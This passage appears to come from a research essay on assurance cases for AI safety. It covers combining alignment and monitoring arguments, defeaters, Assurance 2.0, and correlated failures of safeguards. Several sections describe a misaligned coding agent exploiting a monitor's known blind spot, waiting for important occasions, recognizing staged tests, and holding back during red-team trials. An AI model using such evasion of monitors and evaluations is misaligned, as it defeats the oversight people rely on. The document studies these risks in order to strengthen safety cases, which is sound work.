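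Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, deal with the linked doubts differently, using a rule that does not require them to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarize it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves up to 15% doubt, which is a lot for a claim about such a low failure rate.

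### Whether alignment can be the second channel

Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor checks complicated software. The monitor is the possibly perfect channel, because engineers can keep it small and prove mathematically that it meets its specification. They add a term for anything the monitor and the software share. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the plane's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them still counted as healthy even though it could no longer send commands to the pumps.

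An AI company would probably have to reverse the roles. A monitor that reads an agent's code and reasoning is often an AI model, too complicated for anyone to call perfect, but testers can estimate its miss rate. Alignment looks more like perfection, since it is a lasting property of the agent's model that either holds or does not. The risk would then be at most the monitor's miss rate times the probability of misalignment, and the original figure of 1% would be correct.

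The argument fails because it assumes that B's imperfection gives us no information about A. In a reactor, a burst pipe creates a demand on the protection system whether or not the secondary channel has a design fault. A misaligned AI agent creates the demand itself, and it may choose the kind of harmful act and its timing.

Suppose a monitor faces 100 equally common kinds of sabotage in testing, always misses one of them and always catches the rest, so its average miss rate is 1%. With a 10% chance of misalignment, the product rule gives a risk of 0.1%. But a misaligned agent that knows the monitor's blind spot will use it every time, so the risk is 10%. If the agent has to guess and picks the blind spot half the time, the risk is 5%.

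Choosing the moment also undermines the evidence from a good record. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives the probability that software survives n independent demands as

P(survives n demands) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ,

where p is the probability that it has no faults and f is its failure rate if it does have faults. However large n is, the result never falls below p. A record without failures helps with the second term, because faulty software would probably have failed by now. If a misaligned agent had a 1% chance of revealing itself on each task, then 1,000 clean tasks would reduce a 10% suspicion of misalignment to less than one in 100,000. An agent that waits for an important occasion would have the same clean record as an aligned one, and the suspicion would stay at 10%.

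It's also unclear whether alignment is enough like perfection. If "aligned" means that no input could make the model act harmfully, the probability of imperfection is probably close to 1 for any large neural network, and the bound is then no better than the monitor's miss rate alone. A company could make a narrower claim, such as that the model has no tendency to sabotage safety research. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues take a related approach in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, with a "quasi-perfect" channel whose failure rate is so low that it hardly differs from zero in practice.

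The product can still be useful if the company replaces the monitor's average miss rate with its miss rate against the worst attack that the model could find. To do that, the company must test the monitor against a capable attacker that tries hard to evade it, and argue that the real model would do no better. Alternatively, the company could show that the model cannot predict what the monitor will miss, which would justify treating the model's harmful acts as if they were random draws from the tests.

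### Doubtful assumptions

Similar problems arise when a company uses two legs to support a single claim, such as alignment. Bloomfield and Littlewood separate two reasons for doubting a leg: its evidence may be too weak, or its assumptions may be false. The assumption behind a set of reactor tests, for example, is that the test demands resemble real ones. Let p be the probability that the assumption is false, and let α be the doubt that the evidence leaves even if the assumption is true. If we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, then

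doubt = α(1 − p) + p.

With α and p both at 10%, the doubt is 19%, so confidence in the claim is 81%. More tests would reduce α but could not bring the doubt below p. The same limit applies when a company tests a model for alignment, because the company usually assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong, more tests of the same kind will not raise confidence above 90%.

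A second leg helps because its assumption may be true when the first leg's is false. Let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume, again pessimistically, that two sound legs justify no more confidence than one. The doubt is then α(1 − r) + r, and the benefit of the second leg depends entirely on r.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
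|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% |
| 0% | 90% |

The ceiling of 90% comes from the pessimistic assumption about two sound legs. If two sound legs made the claim certain, and the legs' assumptions were independent, confidence would be 97.2%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be unrealistically optimistic. They also combine a testing leg with a mathematical proof, which makes the claim certain if its own assumption is true. Testing alone gives 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%, but together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. The gain is larger because a sound proof removes the doubt that remains even when the testing leg's assumption is true, and still establishes the claim when that assumption is false.

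Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt independence because engineers who discover that their tests did not resemble real operation will wonder what else they misunderstood, including the specification behind the proof. An author could choose legs with different weaknesses, but would probably have to rely on weaker assumptions and collect more evidence to make up for them. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world had checked one another's work and were still overconfident about its accuracy.

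### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, build a more detailed model of a testing leg and a proof leg. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities directly influence which others. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. In the proof leg, engineers verify the system against a written specification, which may be wrong. In the testing leg, they run thousands of tests and use an "oracle", a procedure that judges whether each response was correct. The oracle may also be wrong, and a mistake in the specification may make a mistake in the oracle more likely.

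The network has six quantities: the system's true failure rate, whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle is correct, the verification result, the test result, and whether the assessor accepts the claim. Littlewood and Wright assume that a system built to a wrong specification is likely to be less reliable. They also assume that any system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure, and they call both of these assumptions conservative. They then work out how much doubt remains after a successful verification and 4,602 tests without a reported failure.

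In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. This large improvement depends on the two possible mistakes being negatively correlated. The specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, so both would be wrong 17.5% of the time if the mistakes were independent, but the example assumes only 10%. (The paper gives the covariance as 0.075, but the probabilities it lists imply −0.075.) The same formula gives about 7% doubt if the mistakes are independent and about 9% if they have an equally strong positive correlation.

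In a second example, errors in the specification and the oracle are positively correlated. Each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and both are wrong 10% of the time, compared with 4% under independence. Verification alone leaves 12% doubt, testing alone 7.4%, and the two together 6.2%. Adding verification to testing therefore removes only about a sixth of the doubt that testing leaves.

Good results can even make the claim less believable. In another example, an assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The assessor expected even a sound system to fail about four in every 10,000 tests, or about seven of these. A broken oracle would explain why no failures appeared, so the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. Since mistakes in the oracle and the specification tend to occur together, the assessor also doubts the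 specification, and therefore the system.

An alignment evaluator could be in a similar position. If earlier models of the same kind misbehaved in a few of every thousand tests and the new one never does, the new model may be better, or it may have learned to recognize tests. The evaluator's confidence should fall only if the second explanation was plausible enough to begin with and would mean the model is probably dangerous.

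Adding a second leg can also lower confidence when each leg would raise it alone. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the assessor starts with 80.0% confidence. Verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. The assessor thought the system was very unlikely to be perfect, and almost any imperfect system would fail verification against a correct specification. Passing verification therefore makes it more likely that the specification is wrong, raising that probability from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7% after both.

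Littlewood and Wright looked for examples of the reverse, in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, and found none. They also proved that this cannot happen in their model if the claim is that the system never fails.

These examples show only that the effect is possible. Littlewood and Wright found them by searching for unusual combinations of beliefs, and they admit that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, such as near certainty that a specification is correct. The two conservative assumptions probably make the effect stronger, because they allow checks against a faulty standard to give perfect results every time. Still, the model surprised the people who built it, even though it has only six quantities. Rushby reports that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments, five of them based on Bayesian networks.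 They got implausible results from all 12 methods by changing the inventors' own examples.

### Varied evidence

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal, so two diverse arguments for a claim should support it more than two similar ones. The thesis is often true, but it has exceptions.

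Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish between two kinds of independence. Two methods may rely on different materials, instruments or theories, or their results may be probabilistically independent. Scientists often check the first kind and assume that it is enough. In one invented case, half the suspects in a murder are from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Blond hair and type A blood are each found in 60% of the suspects from La Jolla and 40% of the others, so each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%, even though the laboratory tests for hair and blood have nothing in common.

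Stegenga and Menon prove that two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis more than either does alone if four conditions hold:

- the first piece supports the hypothesis by itself
- the second piece does too
- the two are independent if the hypothesis is true
- the two are independent if the hypothesis is false.

The last condition is a problem for alignment. Suppose an aligned model always passes two checks, a behavioural test and a review of its activity logs. Suppose also that half of all misaligned models can act covertly and pass each check 90% of the time, while the other half pass each check 10% of the time. A misaligned model then has a 50% chance of passing each check. If the chance of alignment starts at 50%, one pass raises it to 67%. A second pass would raise it to 80% if the checks were independent for misaligned models. But 41% of misaligned models pass both, not 25%, so the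 second pass raises it only to 71%.

Evidence with a shared weakness can also support a true conclusion. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of evidence to argue that DNA was the substance that could pass inherited traits between bacteria. Critics reasonably objected that all six relied on the same purified samples, which might have contained traces of protein, but the conclusion was correct. In another case, several methods of preparing bacteria for the microscope seemed to reveal a new structure inside the cell, the mesosome, but most biologists later decided that the preparation had produced it. Stegenga and Menon use both cases to show that a common cause weakens an argument without settling whether its conclusion is true.

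Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, examine a model in which a source reports on a consequence of a hypothesis. The source may be reliable, or it may be biased and always give the same answer. Evidence can be varied by using separate sources or by testing different consequences. Two sources whose reliability is fully independent always provide more support than two that are reliable or biased together. But testing two different consequences can provide less support than testing the same one twice.

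In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a 50% prior probability and a single source has a 75% chance of being reliable. Each consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. A second report on the same consequence adds nothing, because the source would always give the same answer. A second positive report on a different consequence lowers the probability to 67%. Both consequences would seldom occur together even if the hypothesis were true, so this report makes it more likely that the source always answers yes. The probability of that bias is 8% at the start, 39% after the first report and 67% after the second.

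When the two consequences are either identical or fully independent, this reversal requires them to be more specific than sensitive, meaning that they are more likely to be absent when the hypothesis is false than to be present when it is true. This condition is not sufficient. The reversal is most typical when the consequences are rare, the source is probably unreliable, and its bias is probably towards yes. It occurs in 28% of the model's possible combinations of values with a shared source and in 18% with independent sources, but these figures don't estimate how often it happens in real research. Claveau and Grenier also find numerically that when sources or consequences overlap only in part, a small increase in variety can reduce support in further cases, including some where the sources are probably reliable. They conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb with frequent exceptions.

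Most alignment tests do not have the properties that produce the main reversal. An aligned model will nearly always behave well in a test, and a misaligned one often will too, so good behaviour is a sensitive but not specific sign of alignment. Evidence of misalignment can have those properties, because a misaligned model may seldom show clear signs of deception and an aligned one almost never does. If a single unreliable detector reports two different signs, the two reports together may be weaker evidence than the first alone, and investigators would do better to check the first sign with an independent detector. With the figures in Claveau and Grenier's example, an independent source that confirmed the same consequence would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 79% to about 94%.

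## Specific doubts and whether other evidence can outweigh them

A probability measures how much doubt remains about a claim, but it doesn't identify what the doubt is about. A company that is 90% confident in its coding agent's alignment may doubt the tests, the software that graded them, or the inference from behaviour in tests to behaviour in real use. A good monitor might make up for one of these weaknesses but not another. Some safety engineers therefore list specific doubts and deal with them one at a time, either before calculating a probability or instead of calculating one.

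### Removing reasons for doubt

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) takes the idea from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists should base their trust in a general rule on the variety of circumstances in which it has held up, rather than the number of examples that fit it. In this method, a successful test adds confidence only if it removes a specific doubt.

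Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters into three kinds and illustrate them with the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. The last column applies the same kinds to the argument that a coding agent is aligned because it behaved well in tests.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Harry | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | He renounced his citizenship | It deliberately disabled a safety check in real use |
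| Undermining | The evidence | He was actually born in London | The test results come from an earlier version |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | His parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | It can tell a test from real use |

Only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. An undermining or undercutting defeater damages one argument but leaves the claim open, so a second argument might still establish it. For example, if the agent can recognize tests, the test results may be accurate and the agent may be aligned, but its good behaviour is no longer a reason to think so. Once a company has confirmed a rebutting defeater, further arguments for alignment are useless, although a monitor could still prevent harm.

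The same three researchers, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, give a longer example in a later paper, *Eliminative Induction*. They consider the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no mistakes by users. They then look for reasons this evidence might mislead. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, or there may have been too few trials. In the example, the person making the argument can dismiss these four doubts, but not the doubts that the users or the conditions of use were untypical. Both remaining doubts concern whether trial results carry over to real use, which is also the weak point in most tests of an AI model.

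Goodenough and colleagues accept that an author can always think of another doubt, and they stop when further doubts are no longer credible. If a doubt turns out to be justified, they would either repair the system or narrow the claim. When engineers discover that a device sometimes fails in the cold, for example, they can redesign it or claim only that it works above freezing. A company that can't show its agent is safe to run unsupervised could likewise claim only that it is safe to run with a working monitor. Monitoring can legitimately offset doubts about alignment in this way, provided the company has good evidence for the narrower claim.

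### Counting doubts

Goodenough and colleagues summarize an argument as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. They write four out of six as 4|6 and call it a Baconian probability. It can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves one. A score of 0|6 means that nobody has removed any of the doubts, not that the claim is false.

A small program made up of four blocks of code illustrates the count. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which removes three of the four rebutting defeaters. A short proof removes the only undercutting defeater. Three undermining defeaters remain: the procedure for judging the test may be wrong, the result may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. The total is 4|8,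 meaning that four of the eight defeaters have been removed.

In terms of ordinary probability, the test seems to have achieved almost nothing. If each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an error, the program has a 99.6% chance of being free of them before the test and a 99.9% chance after it. Goodenough and colleagues think that going from none to three out of four rebutting defeaters eliminated better explains why the test was worth running. But that count only records how much checking someone has done, and a manager deciding whether to use the program also needs to know how likely it is to fail.

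In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) objects that the count departs from the theory behind it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalized Bacon's idea, used the notation for ranks. Cohen's example was the zoologist von Frisch, who tested whether bees can distinguish colours by checking whether they returned to sugar on a blue card. Von Frisch had to rule out other explanations, such as the smell or shape of the food source. In Cohen's scheme, researchers in a field list such variables in order of importance, and each test varies everything the earlier tests varied plus one more variable. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore always survived more variations than a hypothesis that passes only the third.

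Ranks of this kind can be compared but not used in arithmetic, because the step from the first rank to the second may be much larger than the step from the third to the fourth. Ranks for different kinds of hypothesis cannot even be compared, except at the extremes of no tests passed and all tests passed. Goodenough and colleagues drop the ordering and the cumulative tests, then add up defeaters from different parts of an argument as if they were all the same size.

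Graydon uses two doubts about a software test to show that doubts are not equally important. The testers may have used the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Only the first deserves much attention, but removing either one gives the same score of 1|2, meaning one of two doubts removed. Similarly, a developer could remove nineteen minor doubts about record-keeping, leave open the possibility that the model recognizes when it is being tested, and report 19|20.

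Goodenough and colleagues reply that a sensible developer would leave trivial doubts off the list. Graydon answers that two honest analysts could still divide the same doubt differently, and Goodenough and colleagues give an example themselves. When they count the blocks in their four-block program, a test removes three of four rebutting defeaters, but when they count possible routes through the program, the same test removes one of two. They conclude that such scores are not comparable and advise readers to concentrate on the doubts that remain. Graydon accepts that a count might still be useful, but knows of no study that has tested this and recommends giving it another name.

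Counting doubts can also mislead when one argument is meant to offset weakness in another. Goodenough and colleagues combine the scores of two subclaims by counting each defeater once, even if it affects both. Suppose an alignment argument and a monitoring argument each have one unresolved doubt. If the doubts are different, the combined case has two, but if they are the same, it has only one and so looks better. That is reasonable when both claims must hold, because one fewer thing could go wrong. But if either argument would be enough, the shared doubt is worse, since it can defeat both at once. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough and colleagues left open why a second argument seems to add confidence.

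### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also address doubts before estimating confidence numerically. Their method, Assurance 2.0, aims for an "indefeasible" case, meaning one whose reviewers are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy. Some known doubts may remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted each one.

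The author begins with the logic. Each step should be deductive if possible, so that the subclaims S₁ to Sₙ imply the claim C above them. A side-claim W closes the gaps:

W and S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ ⇒ C.

An author may argue that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each hazard on a list. This argument depends on the side-claim that the list is complete and covers combinations of hazards. If a step makes its conclusion only probable, Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that a condition is missing and want the author to find it and write it down.

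They split the use of evidence into two steps as well. The first establishes what someone measured, such as "the agent attempted no sabotage in 500 staged tests". The second draws a useful conclusion from it, such as "the agent will not attempt sabotage in real use", which requires a theory connecting the two. They illustrate how the second step can fail with an example from the Second World War. American bombers came back with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour. The measurements were accurate but covered only aircraft that had returned. The statistician Abraham Wald realized that aircraft hit in the engines had mostly been lost, and recommended armouring the engines.

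Reviewers must also judge whether the evidence has enough weight. A high probability for the claim is not sufficient, because it may have been high already. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, which the codebreaker I. J. Good used in wartime, compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Suppose an aligned model passes a set of tests 99% of the time and a misaligned one passes 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 1.1, so a company that was 80% confident in alignment before the tests should be about 81.5% confident after its model passes them. The final figure is high mainly because the company was already confident, since the tests added only about 1.5 percentage points.

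Authors and reviewers look for specific doubts, called defeaters, and attach each one to the relevant part of the argument. While a defeater is open, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported" regardless of the evidence for it, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. Strength elsewhere in the case cannot outweigh an open defeater, so it acts much like a veto threshold. The author can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt.

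Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only when the argument is sound, and they do so by multiplying confidences or adding doubts. They trust the results mainly for comparing versions of a case, finding its weak areas, and deciding how much effort a less critical system deserves.

Residual doubts require a judgement about risk. A system that can tolerate two faults might one day suffer three, and no argument can rule that out. Reviewers consider how likely this is and how bad it would be, then accept or reject the risk and record their decision. The stages overlap here because reviewers cannot call a case sound until they have judged its residual doubts negligible. One safeguard can also most naturally help another at this point. For example, a reviewer who cannot remove a doubt about alignment may reasonably accept it if a reliable monitor would keep the consequences small.

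### Logic first or probability throughout

Other methods carry probabilities through the whole argument from the start. Some use Bayesian networks, as in Littlewood and Wright's models of two-legged arguments. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence about it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main objection is that such methods use probability to measure both confidence in an argument and, implicitly, whether the argument makes sense, and probability is poorly suited to the second task. If an argument is missing a subclaim, for instance, the calculation includes no probability for it, so the total may be high even though the argument is incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that combining the two tasks is why Graydon and Holloway could get implausible results from all the methods they examined.

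Bloomfield and Rushby later stopped recommending their own two simple calculations for general use because the calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument. If each step rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, and the lowest claims each have 99% confidence, multiplication gives 96% one level up but only 7% after four levels. Yet aviation standards require an extra layer of detailed requirements for more critical aircraft software, because two small steps that engineers can check are more convincing than one large one. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts adjust the figures to reflect this, which makes the figures more sensible but also more subjective.

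A verdict of "sound", however, does not come in degrees. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that if reviewers lower the threshold for evidence and the author supplies less of it, the case remains sound, although everyone should trust the case less. Bayesian networks can show that two claims are likely to fail together, and both they and Dempster–Shafer theory can represent arguments where one claim backs up another. The simple formulas of Assurance 2.0 treat every subclaim as necessary, so they cannot show the benefit of a backup.

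The two approaches conflict less over safeguards that work some of the time. A company can argue deductively that a monitor misses no more than 5% of harmful acts, even though it could not honestly claim that the monitor catches them all. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting such numbers inside the claims. The approaches disagree mostly about confidence in the argument itself. The logic-first approach prevents a serious doubt from being averaged away, but some doubts about AI models may be impossible to refute at present. If reviewers must either accept those as residual doubts or reject every case, the decision depends on the final judgement, which is the least formal part of the method.

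### Applying the method to frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks, adapted from a published template. The top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper looks closely at one small part of the case, the claim that the company would detect a kind of attack nobody has seen before and take the system offline within seven days. This claim rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and the company switches the system off within one more. All the details are hypothetical.

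The search for defeaters found serious doubts even here. Attackers sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. Executives under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure, even if the company has tested it successfully. This second doubt is an undercutting defeater, because the test can be genuine and still be a poor guide to a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company also look for such doubts, since people who write a safety case have a motive to believe it. They cite a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch.

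Their calculation covered seven components: the three subclaims' evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. With example figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, and some doubt about the side-claims, multiplication gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day limit. Adding the doubts gave zero. For 95% confidence overall, every component would need about 99.3%, whichever method they used:

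0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95, and 1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95.

Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely hard to reach, especially for predictions about how people will behave. A complete case would have many more components, and 95% might not be enough for a severe risk.

Barrett and colleagues do not conclude that AI safety cases are hopeless. Their figures assume that every component is necessary, and they suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might do better. They propose a special kind of step for arguing that two pieces of evidence depend on sufficiently different mechanisms and therefore justify more confidence together. They also note that the three activities may share staff, money and research, so their failures may not be independent.

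To estimate the probabilities, the researchers set up a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 40 different expert roles. The copies made estimates, saw a summary of the others' answers, and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus, by the measure the researchers used. It then gave seven of the template's eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of being justified. It gave the eighth, that models might scheme and evade fine-tuning, a 19% chance. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows only that the method is consistent. All 50 copies have the same training, so if it left them with a mistaken view of scheming models, giving them different roles would probably not correct it.

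Residual risk was the hardest part. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize doubts about logical gaps, evidence, and reasoning that is valid but wrong for the setting. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add doubts about outside conditions the developer cannot control. They also found that Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to assess the risk from each residual doubt but gives no method for doing so.

Developers cannot test a model for abilities that nobody has thought of, so in this example they plan to watch for unexpected attacks after deployment. But monitoring may also miss unfamiliar attacks, so the doubt that weakens the inability claim also weakens the monitoring claim meant to compensate for it. To accept that doubt, reviewers would have to estimate the likelihood and harm of an attack they cannot describe, which may be close to impossible. Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty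 in other AI safety cases. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm that nobody predicted.

They also leave open whether removing a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. This probably depends on what the assessor assumed beforehand. An assessor who had already allowed for the possibility that a model recognizes tests should become more confident after ruling it out. If the possibility had never occurred to them, they should become less confident when they first consider it, and may end up roughly where they began after ruling it out.

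### A model that recognizes tests

In a hypothetical case, a company gives its coding agent 500 staged opportunities to sabotage a project, and the agent takes none of them. The company concludes that the agent is aligned. A reviewer objects that the agent can probably tell staged opportunities from real ones. This objection undercuts the alignment argument, and another 500 tests of the same kind would not answer it.

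The company replies that it also has a monitor, which checks each of the agent's actions before the action takes effect. In trials, the monitor caught 190 of 200 harmful actions. Whether this answers the reviewer depends on where the 200 actions came from.

If human testers or a different AI model wrote the sabotage attempts used to test the monitor, the agent took no part in the trials. Its ability to recognize tests then couldn't have affected the result, so the doubt doesn't weaken the monitoring claim. But if the company told the agent itself to attempt sabotage and counted how often the monitor caught it, a misaligned agent could have recognized the exercise and held back its best methods, so the same doubt weakens both claims.

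Other kinds of evidence for monitoring divide in the same way.

| Evidence for the monitoring claim | Does the doubt undercut it? |
|---|---|
| The monitor caught attacks written by testers or another model | No, though the agent's own attacks may be harder to catch |
| The monitor caught attacks that the agent made on request | Yes, because the agent may have held back |
| The monitor raised no alarms during the staged tests | Yes, because the agent may have behaved well only for the tests |
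| The agent's written reasoning revealed its plans in every exercise | Yes, because it may write differently in real use |
| Engineers have verified that no action takes effect without the monitor's approval | No, because this depends on the software around the agent |

Suppose there was a 20% chance that an agent was misaligned before the staged tests. Half of all misaligned agents can recognize the tests and always pass, while the rest pass only 10% of the time. Aligned agents always pass. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment is still about 12%, and ten out of eleven misaligned agents that pass can recognize tests. If the monitor really misses 5% of misaligned agents' harmful actions, the chance that the agent is misaligned and the monitor misses a given attempt is about 0.6%. But suppose the 5% comes from exercises in which the agent played the attacker, that agents able to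 recognize tests held back in them, and that the monitor would miss 60% of those agents' real attempts. The risk is then about 6.6%, eleven times as high, although the company would have recorded the same miss rate in both cases.

Outside attackers must be capable enough to stand in for the agent, but the company can ensure this without relying on the agent's honesty. The company should also make sure the monitor covers all of the agent's work, because an agent that can distinguish tests from real use might also learn to recognize when its work is unsupervised, and wait until then to misbehave.

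In Assurance 2.0, the company couldn't keep a top claim that depends on alignment and use the monitor to compensate for the open doubt, because the doubt would leave that claim unsupported. It could instead claim that serious harm is unlikely to go unnoticed whatever the agent's goals, and support this with the monitoring evidence. Or it could accept the doubt about tests as a residual doubt because the monitor limits the damage. That reason is sound if the evidence for the monitor comes from outside attackers, but circular if it comes from the agent's own attacks, because the monitor's good record is then trustworthy only if the doubt is mistaken.

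The general rule is that a second leg can cover a doubt that is peculiar to the first, but not one that both share. Bloomfield and Rushby's mathematics of diverse evidence supports it. For a claim C and two pieces of evidence,

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence. It is largest when, even given E₁, we would expect E₂ if the claim were true and be surprised by it if the claim were false. If an agent's ability to recognize tests could explain both its clean record and the monitor's success against it, the monitor's success is not very surprising given the clean record, so it raises confidence only a little. The agent's ability could not explain the monitor's success against outside attackers, so that result raises confidence more.

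A reviewer has to apply the rule to each doubt separately. The monitor in the first version of the example covers the doubt about staged tests, but it might not cover one about the company's records if the same team kept the records for both sets of trials. The second leg must also be strong enough to support the claim alone, because it is needed when the first leg fails. The rule works only for doubts that someone has thought of, so two arguments with no known weakness in common may still share an unknown one.

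## Experiments and analyses on whether safeguards fail together

Two arguments for the safety of an AI system may share a weakness that nobody has noticed. Researchers can't look for such a weakness directly, but they can build several programs or safeguards for the same job and count how often they fail together. Software engineers did this with human programmers in the 1980s, and two groups repeated it with language models in 2026.

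The results bear on defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safeguards so that a system stays safe when some fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cite it as part of their approach to safety. Defence in depth is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than one safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

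The best safeguard to add may therefore be a less reliable one. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, but always alongside the first, doesn't reduce the risk, whereas adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, cuts the chance that both fail to 3%. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research, where they would often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones with common weaknesses.

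### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Early estimates of its reliability assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

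Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, to avoid filtering out the same faults from every program. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

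Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far beyond what chance could explain. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but other programmers tested for only one of these. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The shared faults appeared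 at both universities, so local teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification either, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

Their tables also give some support to defence in depth. An average program failed on about 702 cases per million. Two programs picked at random failed together on about 13, so the second would have been right in about 98% of the cases where the first was wrong. If two programs with the average failure rate had failed independently, they would have failed together on only about 0.5 cases per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the joint failure rate by a factor of about 26, but adding the second program would still have been well worthwhile.

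The experiment used one problem, short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and mostly students with less than a year of outside experience. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Inexperience does not fully explain the shared mistakes, because the programmer who knew most about such systems also made several of them.

### Why separate work does not give separate failures

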